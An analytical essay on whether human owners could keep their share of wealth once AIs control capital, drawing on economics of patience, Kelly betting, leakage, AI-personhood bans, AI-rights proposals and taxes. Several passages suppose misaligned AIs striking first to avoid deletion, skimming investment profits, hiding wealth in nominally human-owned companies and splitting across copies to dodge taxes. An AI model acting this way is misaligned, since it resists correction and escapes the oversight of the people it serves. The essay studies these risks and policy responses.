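A result in economics suggests that even a slight difference in patience is eventually decisive. In 1928 Frank Ramsey guessed that society would divide into "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level." Becker confirmed this for an economy in a steady state in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980). In his model, households live forever, earn wages and cannot borrow. Each household discounts the future at its own fixed rate, and each additional unit of capital earns less than the last.

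If one household discounts the future by 3 percent a year and the others by 5 percent, the patient household keeps saving as long as capital earns more than 3 percent. Its saving pushes the return down, and once the return falls below 5 percent, the others start spending their capital. Eventually the return settles at 3 percent, the patient household owns all the capital, and the others live on wages.

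Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, report that when households make decisions at separate dates, the economy can cycle or behave chaotically, and even the most patient household can run out of capital repeatedly. They prove that if time instead runs continuously, the most patient household owns everything after a finite time.

Full automation would break two of Becker's assumptions. Impatient people might have no wages to live on, and the return on capital might not fall as capital accumulated. If it didn't fall, impatient people could keep getting richer even as their share of total wealth shrank. For someone who lives entirely on investments and values each percentage increase in her spending equally, wealth grows at the rate of return minus her discount rate. At a return of 30 percent, the wealth of people who discounted the future by 3 percent would grow by 27 percent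 a year. The wealth of AIs that discounted it by 1 percent would grow by 29 percent, so AIs that started with a hundredth as much would catch up after about 230 years. If the discount rates differed by only a tenth of a percentage point, catching up would take 4,600 years, so Becker's result is of little use for predicting how soon humans would lose their share.

AIs with goals of their own might well be more patient than people. An AI that cares only about the far future has no reason to discount it, whereas people die and care less about their heirs' money than about their own. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that around half of what people leave behind is money they had meant to spend but died too early to use.

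Growth itself can also widen the gap. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, explain that in a growing economy, the long-run winner also depends on how quickly additional consumption loses its value. Economists often measure this with a number, γ. For an investor with no wages and a constant return, wealth grows at

(rate of return − discount rate) ÷ γ

Suppose people and AIs both discount the future by 2 percent a year, but γ is 2 for people and 1 for AIs. At a return of 5 percent, human wealth grows by 1.5 percent a year and AI-controlled wealth by 3 percent, so the AIs catch up in about 300 years. At a return of 30 percent, the growth rates are 14 and 28 percent, and the AIs catch up in 33 years.

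People who expect to be far richer in a few years have little reason to save now, because the extra money will hardly matter to them by then. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible may value the billionth paperclip as much as the first, so expecting to be richer would not give it the same reason to spend early.

### Who invests better

Owners who save all their income can still fall behind by risking too much or too little of their wealth. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2016) gave people $25 and half an hour to bet on a coin they knew had a 60 percent chance of landing heads. Players could bet any part of their money on each flip, and a winning bet won them an amount equal to their stake.

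Betting everything on heads gives the highest average winnings, but a single tails loses all the money. Betting a fixed fraction of the money on each flip works better, and the result depends heavily on the fraction. The table shows what $25 becomes after 100 flips, of which 60 land heads.

| Fraction bet on each flip | Money after 100 flips |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | $60 |
| 20 percent | $187 |
| 50 percent | $0.84 |
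| 100 percent | nothing |

The Kelly rule is to bet the fraction of one's wealth that maximizes its expected logarithm, which also gives the fastest growth in the long run. For an even-money bet won with probability p, that fraction is 2p − 1, or 20 percent for this coin, and the player's money then typically grows by about 2 percent a flip. Many people don't find a rule like this on their own, and 28 percent of the 61 players went bust even though the odds were in their favour.

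In a market, the odds depend on what everyone else buys. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that an investor in such a market does best by saving at least as large a fraction of her wealth as anyone else and dividing her money among the possible outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities. If only one investor does this, she eventually owns everything.

Suppose humans hold 99 units of wealth and an AI holds 1, and both save at the same rate. In each round, one asset pays out if some event happens and another pays out if it doesn't. The event has a 60 percent chance of happening, and the AI puts 60 percent of its money in the first asset and 40 percent in the second. The humans think the chance is 50 percent and split their money evenly. Whatever the prices are, the AI's wealth relative to the humans' rises by a fifth when the event happens and falls by a fifth when it doesn't. This ratio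 compounds at about 2 percent a round on average, so the AI catches up after about 230 rounds.

If the humans had estimated the chance at 59 percent, the AI would need about 22,000 rounds. An error a tenth as large costs them about a hundredth as much. Human owners could therefore nearly close this part of the gap with advisers only slightly worse than the AIs' own.

Patience can make up for bad forecasts. Blume and Easley define a trader's survival index as the logarithm of her discount factor minus a measure of how far her beliefs are from the truth. In an economy that can't grow past some limit, any trader whose index is below the highest one eventually loses everything. By this index, an AI that discounted the future by 1 percent a year could end up with all the wealth of people who discounted it by 2 percent, even if the people knew that the true chance of an event was 60 percent and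 the AI thought it was 53.

If people generally invested worse than AIs, a lucky few would probably not keep up the human share of wealth, even with eight billion people investing. Blume and Easley show that for any fixed number of traders with mistaken beliefs, each one's share eventually shrinks towards nothing, and so does the total. This contradicts some economists' argument that a lucky few would keep up such a group's share.

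These results mostly assume that traders can bet on every possible outcome. Without such markets, a better-informed trader can lose out to less-informed ones. For example, over-optimistic buyers may push asset prices so high that a well-informed trader prefers to spend her money now, and she then loses her share of the market because she saves too little.

Trammell and Patel make a similar claim about the very long run. They assume that everyone saves at the same rate and can choose from the same investments, and that some investors roughly follow the Kelly rule. Under these assumptions, the probability that these investors together own at least 99.9 percent of the world's wealth, or any other share below 100 percent, approaches 1 over time. They don't estimate how long this would take, and the investors could be humans as well as AIs.

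In *Dreamtime Finance*, Hanson quotes research that helps explain why the Kelly rule does so well. Once investors who follow it set the prices, no other strategy grows as fast. Until then, the fastest strategy depends on what other investors do, so another rule may do better for a while.

None of this shows that AIs would be better investors. In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents detailed data on a simulated season of English Premier League football and told them to grow their betting money as much as possible over the long run. Models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lost money, according to Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026). But most human gamblers lose money too, and much stronger models have come out since that test in April 2026.

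### How much a small leak matters

Even if human owners saved and invested as skillfully as AIs, their share of wealth would shrink if some of their profits went to AIs. Millidge argues that the owners of a fast-growing economy can keep their share only if they capture all of the new value. If 1 percent goes to newcomers, the newcomers own 1 percent of capital in the next round, and the owners' share keeps shrinking. He concludes that a few "economic generations" would dilute the owners' power almost entirely.

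He is right that any steady leak shrinks the owners' share, but the speed depends on the size of the leak. Let e stand for leakage, the fraction of new value that AIs end up controlling. Suppose humans hold 99 of 100 units, total wealth doubles and e is 1 percent. The humans' 99 units produce another 99, of which they keep 98.01, so they now hold 197.01 of 200 units, or 98.5 percent. The AIs' single unit has become 2.99. In general, each doubling of total wealth multiplies the human share by

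1 − e/2

With a leak of 1 percent, the human share takes about 138 doublings of wealth to halve. At today's growth rate of around 3 percent a year, that would take more than 3,000 years. Even if wealth doubled every year, it would take about 138 years.

Growth would probably end long before then, because 138 doublings would multiply the world's wealth by a number with 42 digits. The Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses, so after about 44 doublings, humanity would be using all of the Sun's output. Wealth could double more times than energy use if machines became more efficient or reached other stars, but 44 is a reasonable benchmark.

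| Leakage | Doublings until the human share halves | Human share after 44 doublings, starting from 99 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 138 | 79 percent |
| 4 percent | 34 | 41 percent |
| 10 percent | 14 | 10 percent |
| 25 percent | 5.2 | 0.3 percent |
| 50 percent | 2.4 | almost nothing |

The formula assumes that leaked wealth starts earning for the AIs only after each doubling. If it starts earning at once, the human share halves in 100 doublings if 1 percent leaks and in 2 doublings if 50 percent leaks, which doesn't change the result much.

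Millidge's "few generations" is therefore far too short for a 1 percent leak but about right for a 50 percent leak. He thinks the real leak is large, estimating that established owners probably received less than half of the new value in the Industrial Revolution and probably receive less than half today.

But most of what those owners missed went to other people, so it would count as leakage only if AIs took those people's place and kept the gains.

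*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) treats capital owned by an autonomous AI exactly like capital owned by foreigners, because a country's residents receive no profits from either. The distinction matters a lot for the human share of control, since foreign owners are human. The paper takes the AI-owned fraction as given and doesn't model how it would grow.

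Nobody has measured e for AI managers, and economists' models of agency rents can't determine its size. It also might not stay constant. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models an economy in which only work that people have time to check adds to useful output. In the model, AI agents whose work goes unchecked use up capital without producing anything of value. As AI improves, agents can do more work, but people have hardly any more time to check it, so the unchecked part grows.

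Some of that loss would be waste, which makes people poorer without enriching AIs. But if leakage rose in the same way, a small leak today would be weak evidence that the human share will last. If leakage started at 1 percent and rose by one percentage point with each doubling, the human share would halve in 16 doublings, compared with 138 if leakage stayed at 1 percent.

### What could keep the gap small

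The people who own most of the capital spend very little of it. Someone with $100 billion who spends $100 million a year spends 0.1 percent of their wealth. If this were the only difference between human owners and AIs, the AIs would need about 4,600 years to catch up. With γ at 2 and a return of 30 percent, the growth formula implies that people would spend 16 percent of their wealth every year, and it is hard to see how a billionaire could spend that much. Some purchases by very rich people, such as a famous painting or a beach, also just transfer money to another human.

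This seems a strong reply to worries about saving. It doesn't assume that AI is aligned, since people can choose not to spend money regardless of what AIs want. But their savings also have to earn as much as the AIs' money does, and people would need AI managers for that. The reply works best when a few people own nearly everything. The median American household could not live on a tenth of 1 percent of its wealth.

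Another reply is that people can use the same AI advisers as everyone else. Trammell and Patel expect that anyone will be able to buy the best investment advice available for their budget. They mention two exceptions. Large investors may pay less for good advice per dollar invested than small ones, and some firms may earn more for a time because of private knowledge that took years to gather. They think such knowledge will lose its value as the world changes.

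This reply holds only if the adviser is aligned. An adviser with its own goals might invest well and keep part of the profit. Even if an aligned adviser does what its owner wants, her wealth may grow more slowly than an AI's. Suppose she can't bear large losses and tells it to bet only 5 percent of her money on each flip of the 60 percent coin. Her money grows by 0.9 percent a flip, while an AI that follows the Kelly rule grows its money by 2 percent. If the AI starts with 1 unit and she starts with 99, it catches up after about 400 flips. Her caution is reasonable, since the Kelly rule is best only for someone who cares about the logarithm of her wealth.

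A human majority could also take back some of the AIs' gains through taxes. Christiano suggested that it might tax savers. The tax wouldn't have to single out AI-controlled wealth, which may be hard to identify when humans hold the title to it. If the growth gap were 5 points and people received and reinvested all the revenue, a 2 percent yearly tax on all wealth would keep the human share from falling below 40 percent, and a 5 percent tax would prevent the decline.

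*Dos Capital* points out that AIs don't consume in the ordinary sense, so a tax on consumption would fall on people and widen the gap. Taxing wealth requires a government that people still control and AI systems that obey that government when they assess and collect the tax, but the AIs that control the wealth don't need to be aligned.

Finally, the human share might stop falling when growth ends. Once machines have filled the world and nearly all income goes to the owners of natural resources, nobody can increase their share by building more machines. A family that owned a thousandth of all land and energy, and spent only the rent, would still own a thousandth a million years later. The AIs that own the rest would have to respect the family's title, but they wouldn't have to be aligned.

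But even if AIs could no longer build faster than people, they could still gradually buy people's property if people wanted to spend more than their rental income. The economy in Becker's result has also stopped growing, and the most patient household owns all of it. An end to growth would preserve only the share people still had, which would be about a tenth of the world's wealth after 44 doublings with a 10 percent leak.

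## Rules and institutions meant to protect the human share

The most direct way to keep wealth in human hands is to prevent AI systems from owning any, and American law already does this. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) explains that American law doesn't recognise AI systems as legal persons, so they have no rights or duties of their own. An AI therefore can't own shares, and whatever it earns belongs to its owner.

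### Bans on AI ownership

Legislators in 12 American states have introduced bills against AI personhood since 2022, and four states have enacted them: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. In Idaho, the public debate was mostly about rights for animals and the environment, and AI received little attention. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2. It also lists Tennessee's bill as pending in June, but the legislative tracker FastDemocracy shows that it became law in April.

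These laws have little immediate effect because AIs already had no rights. They mainly stop judges from creating such rights. They help keep the human share of wealth at 100 percent, but they don't ensure that legal title gives owners control, which is the third premise of the fixed-share argument.

The bans may not stop an AI from controlling a company that no human owns. A company is a legal person and can own property, whoever makes its decisions. About a decade ago, the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, write into its operating agreement that the company will do whatever a certain program decides, and then resign as its only member. The company would keep its bank account without having a human owner. The human share of wealth would then fall below 100 percent, even though no AI legally owned anything.

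Other lawyers, including Matthew Scherer, doubt that courts would accept this. Many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, and legislators didn't write them with ownerless companies in mind. Bayern thinks that an operating agreement could override some of these rules and that two companies could own each other.

AI Frontiers points out that the bans don't address whether non-persons can run a corporation, and the wording of the statutes supports this. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to grant legal personhood to AI or recognise it. The code's definition of legal personhood includes the rights and obligations of persons other than individuals (Utah Code, 2024), so Utah can't give an AI a status like a corporation's. But a court that enforced a memberless company's contract would be recognising the company, not the program.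 Tennessee's law excludes AI, software and all machines from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. That should stop a program from being a member or manager where the code requires a person, but Bayern's company has no members, and its program holds no office.

Some newer bills, including Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* and Missouri's *HB 1746*, would declare AI systems nonsentient as well as deny them personhood. According to AI Frontiers, the newer bills would also bar AIs from owning property and holding corporate office. A human director who signed whatever an AI recommended would probably satisfy the ban on AIs holding office.

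### Giving AIs something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that keeping AIs as property makes a catastrophic conflict more likely. They consider misaligned AIs of moderate power, which could do great harm but couldn't be sure of winning a war without heavy losses. The owner of such an AI can lawfully delete it, and has good reason to, because an AI that pursues its own goals wastes the owner's computing power. An AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first, and people who realise that have a reason to strike before it does. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game with the following payoffs.

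| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000, although both would get 3,000 if they held back. Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect deletion.

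A right not to be deleted might help, but only if the payoffs are large enough for both sides to prefer the arrangement. Suppose humans still make the AIs work for them but treat them well enough that the AIs get 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AIs then prefer obeying to fighting, which would get them 1,000, and humans prefer the arrangement to leaving the AIs alone, which would get them 3,000. But if a one-sided attack yields only 3,999, there isn't enough to divide, because the AIs need more than 1,000 and humans need more than 3,000. The AIs would also have reason to doubt that humans would respect the right, since humans would gain by violating it.

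Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI could then, for example, sell a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and the two can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each has gained more than the 5,000 a successful attack would have brought.

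Trade doesn't remove the danger completely, because if each side expects the other to attack, attacking is still better than holding back and getting nothing. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak, so that AIs have reason to expect peace. *Give AIs a stake in the future* similarly argues that people's shares, and any taxes on AIs that pay for a basic income, will be worth something only if AIs have an interest in keeping the legal system. Assadi's argument that AIs would hesitate to rob humans also depends on AIs owning property.

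The calculation leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would in general only increase the number of trades needed. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, which is less than an attack brings. Trade is worth more than an attack only if the discount is below 0.06 percent per trade. A chance that trade will soon end because people have nothing left to sell has the same effect as a discount.

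Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal stops working if people have nothing to offer, but they think that could take a long time to happen. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers and that does every job better than people. If computer chips are its scarcest resource, it may still pay people to maintain its machines, because using chips to control a repair robot would mean finding fewer primes. If energy is its scarcest resource, the AI would do better to take the energy that people live on.

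In the fixed-share argument, though, people do no work and can trade only what they own. AIs might keep the peace to buy those assets, but Salib and Goldstein note that this incentive ends once the resources have been transferred. Owners who relied on this incentive for their safety would be selling the share they wanted to protect.

Another of their examples suggests that peace may require humans to own less. If a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, each can expect 40 percent from fighting. AIs would then accept any settlement that gave them more than 40 percent, which leaves at most 60 percent for humans. Humans could safely keep 99 percent only if the AIs had almost no chance of winning.

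### What to do about AI fortunes

The same rights would let AIs save and invest without limit. When a reader asked whether AIs would end up owning everything, one of the two authors replied that they might own almost all of it, but that total wealth would be so great that people would still be immensely rich by today's standards. He compared humans to South Korea, which grew rich by trading with a richer country.

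Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a short companion piece, gives a similar answer. It argues that AIs will work harder and invent more if they keep what they earn, so the economy will grow faster. Even if AIs consumed half of all resources, people would be better off once the economy was more than twice the size it would otherwise have been. That would take about 70 years if growth were one percentage point faster, and 14 years if it were five points faster. If AIs consumed 99 percent, the economy would have to be more than 100 times as large. This argument defends people's living standards but doesn't protect their share. To deal with inequality, the piece proposes taxing large fortunes, whether humans or AIs hold them.

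Salib and Goldstein would also attach duties to the rights. AIs could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve their own abilities without human oversight, and they would have to disclose how they used their computing power. The penalty for a violation would depend on how much it helped the AI gain power, even if the violation had not yet caused harm. Such duties could make a rich AI less dangerous, but the AI would still decide how to use a growing share of the world's resources.

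The reader who raised the worry suggested capping the wealth that AIs can own and giving property rights only to the first AIs, not to every later copy. A cap on each AI's wealth would achieve little without a limit on copying. If each AI could own $1 million, a billion copies could own $1,000 trillion. A cap on AIs' total wealth, such as 10 percent of the world's wealth, would protect the human share directly.

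But a cap weakens the incentive that the rights are meant to create. If it stopped an AI's gains from trade at 4,000, attacking would again be the better choice, because a successful attack is worth 5,000. Limiting what AIs own but not what they use would partly solve this. An AI that wanted prime numbers could rent computers to look for them, and would keep gaining from trade without accumulating capital. Such a limit would not satisfy an AI that wanted influence over the future, and that AI might also hide its wealth in companies that humans own on paper.

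Beren Millidge would rather prevent self-supporting, autonomous AIs from existing. This fits the fixed-share argument much better, because AIs would then control far less wealth that could grow. Salib and Goldstein say it might be wise to forbid dangerous misaligned AIs, but they see political, geostrategic and practical barriers.

A self-supporting AI would be hard to tell from an ordinary company. Under full automation, an AI might run a business, pay for its chips and electricity out of the revenue, and send dividends to an owner who never checks on it. It becomes self-supporting if the dividends stop and nobody can switch it off. Inspectors would have to check that owners still received the profits and could stop the AI.

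The ban wouldn't have to work perfectly from the first day. If an illegal AI controlled a millionth of the world's wealth, and its wealth grew 5 percentage points a year faster than human wealth, it would take about 276 years to catch up. With a 50-point gap, it would take about 28 years. But an illegal AI would expect to be deleted if found, which is the situation Salib and Goldstein want to avoid. The ban seems better for people who can enforce it and want to keep nearly all wealth, while property rights make more sense for people who expect misaligned AIs to exist anyway and mainly want to survive alongside them.

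### From basic income to kill switches

Neither approach would help the many people who own almost nothing. Trammell and Ho compare the main proposals for sharing the gains from automation by how much control over capital each gives people. They begin with philanthropy, in which the owners of robots give money away because other owners expect them to. Recipients control nothing, and the arrangement could end if the owners changed their minds. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

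With a universal basic income, the government pays everyone cash. People control the capital behind the payments only by voting for politicians, who can tax and regulate companies that do business in the country. Recipients could save part of the money and buy shares or a farm. If they spent it all, they would depend on the next payment, and a government that no longer needed their work might reduce it.

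A sovereign wealth fund gives the public somewhat more control, because the state owns shares and can vote them. The fund also keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad, where the state may be unable to tax it. But citizens control the fund only if they control the government. If officials let an AI decide how to vote the shares, they may be as unable as any other shareholder to judge its decisions. A fund large enough to support the government without taxes could also make it less dependent on its citizens, as oil revenue has done in some countries.

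Under universal basic capital, people own shares directly. They receive the dividends and, if the shares carry votes, can vote without going through the state. Trammell and Ho note that this doesn't always give people more control in practice, since a democratic fund that votes a large block of shares may influence a company more than millions of separate shareholders do.

People can also lose capital by selling it. Between 1992 and 1994, Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply or put them into funds that failed, and ownership soon became very concentrated. A government could forbid people to sell their shares, but then they might be stuck with declining companies, as British landed families were with their estates. A better rule would let people exchange one investment for another but not spend the capital.

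Trammell and Ho ask why the state should give people capital instead of cash, since people could buy shares with a basic income. People might save too little because they are used to living on wages. Widespread ownership might protect everyone, not only shareholders, from a few very powerful owners. The state might also invest more cheaply than small savers can, especially in private companies that accept only large investors.

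Trammell and Ho's most extreme proposal adds a kill switch. Each citizen would own some valuable equipment and a device that could direct it, shut it down or even destroy it. People could then stop their machines from working, much as workers can go on strike. The other proposals rely on courts and officials to enforce owners' rights, but a working switch doesn't, so this is the only one that directly addresses both the second premise (that others respect human titles) and the third.

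The switch has to keep working, though, and AIs would probably build and maintain it. Accidents and blackmail are further problems. If ten million people had switches and each had a one-in-a-million chance of misusing theirs in a given year, about ten would do so every year. If someone who owned a ten-thousandth of a power station had her own switch, she could cut off everyone else. To avoid this, she would have to share the decision with the other owners, and many small shareholders would again find it difficult to act together.

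A switch that destroys only human property is also a weaker deterrent than it seems, because AIs that attacked would still gain whatever survived. Threatening something AIs themselves need would deter them more. Salib and Goldstein suggest an emergency system that would cripple production of the most advanced chips, which might hurt AIs badly but people only modestly. The system might deter AIs even if it had only a fair chance of working.

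### Taxing wealth and limiting saving

Trammell and Ho leave aside how governments would pay for these schemes. If nearly all income went to capital, most of the money would have to come from taxes on capital or land. A tax on all wealth can offset the faster growth of AI-controlled wealth if the government invests the revenue for people. A progressive tax, with higher rates on larger fortunes, would also reduce inequality among humans.

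AIs could avoid a progressive tax more easily than people can. Suppose the tax takes 5 percent a year of any wealth above $10 million. An AI that controlled $1 billion would owe $49.5 million. If it divided the money equally among a hundred companies, each run by a copy of itself and each with a different human owner on paper, it would owe nothing. Tax authorities can add up the wealth of companies that share an owner, but it is much harder to prove that a hundred AIs share a goal. A flat tax would raise the same amount however the AI divided its wealth.

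A progressive tax that only humans paid could even reduce the human share. The biggest taxpayers would be the very rich, who save nearly everything and whose fortunes are the human wealth most likely to keep up with AI-controlled wealth. If the government gave the revenue to people who spent it, human wealth would grow more slowly while AI-controlled wealth grew as before.

One way to keep the revenue invested is to collect it in shares. In 2021 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed that large companies pay a yearly tax of 2.5 percent of their market value, paid in shares to a fund for American citizens. If citizens kept all the shares, they would own half of each company after about 28 years. The tax would also reach companies founded after it began, once they were large enough, so citizens wouldn't have to guess which new industries would grow.

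A government could instead set a minimum for spending, as the United States does for private foundations, which must pay out about 5 percent of their investment assets each year. If people and AIs earned the same return but people spent 3 percent of their wealth a year and AIs spent nothing, requiring AIs to pay out 3 percent would close the gap. The money would have to go to people, because an AI that used it to buy itself more chips would be investing it. That would make the rule much like a tax. The rule should exempt people, since forcing the thriftiest to spend more would reduce the human share.

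Limits on how long wealth can grow untouched have a precedent. The London merchant Peter Thellusson, who died in 1797, left most of his fortune to accumulate until all his sons and grandsons then living had died. Some people feared that it would become large enough to endanger the country, and in 1800 Parliament generally limited such arrangements in later wills to 21 years. The fears were exaggerated. By the time Thellusson's heirs received the money in the 1850s, legal costs and bad management had left not much more than the original sum, though a capable AI trustee would probably waste less.

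All these measures are weaker if capital can move abroad. If moving a data centre costs a tenth of its value, its owner recovers that cost in about two years by avoiding a 5 percent annual wealth tax. Chips that depreciate by 30 percent a year lose about two-thirds of their value in three years, so owners may not need to move them and can install the replacements in another country.

Governments can tax residents on what they own anywhere, tax them when they leave, or tax land, which can't move. Countries can also agree on a minimum rate, as more than 130 did in 2021 for large companies' profits. They agreed on 15 percent, but companies based in the United States, which include most of the leading AI developers, later won an exemption from the main parts of the agreement. If a company moves abroad, shares protect citizens better than a local tax, because shareholders are still entitled to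 any dividends it pays. But AI managers might start a new company abroad and gradually move the business there, leaving citizens with shares in the old one.

Bans on AI ownership have the same weakness. If one country let AIs own companies, those companies could do business in many others. Utah's statute might not stop them from trading in Utah.
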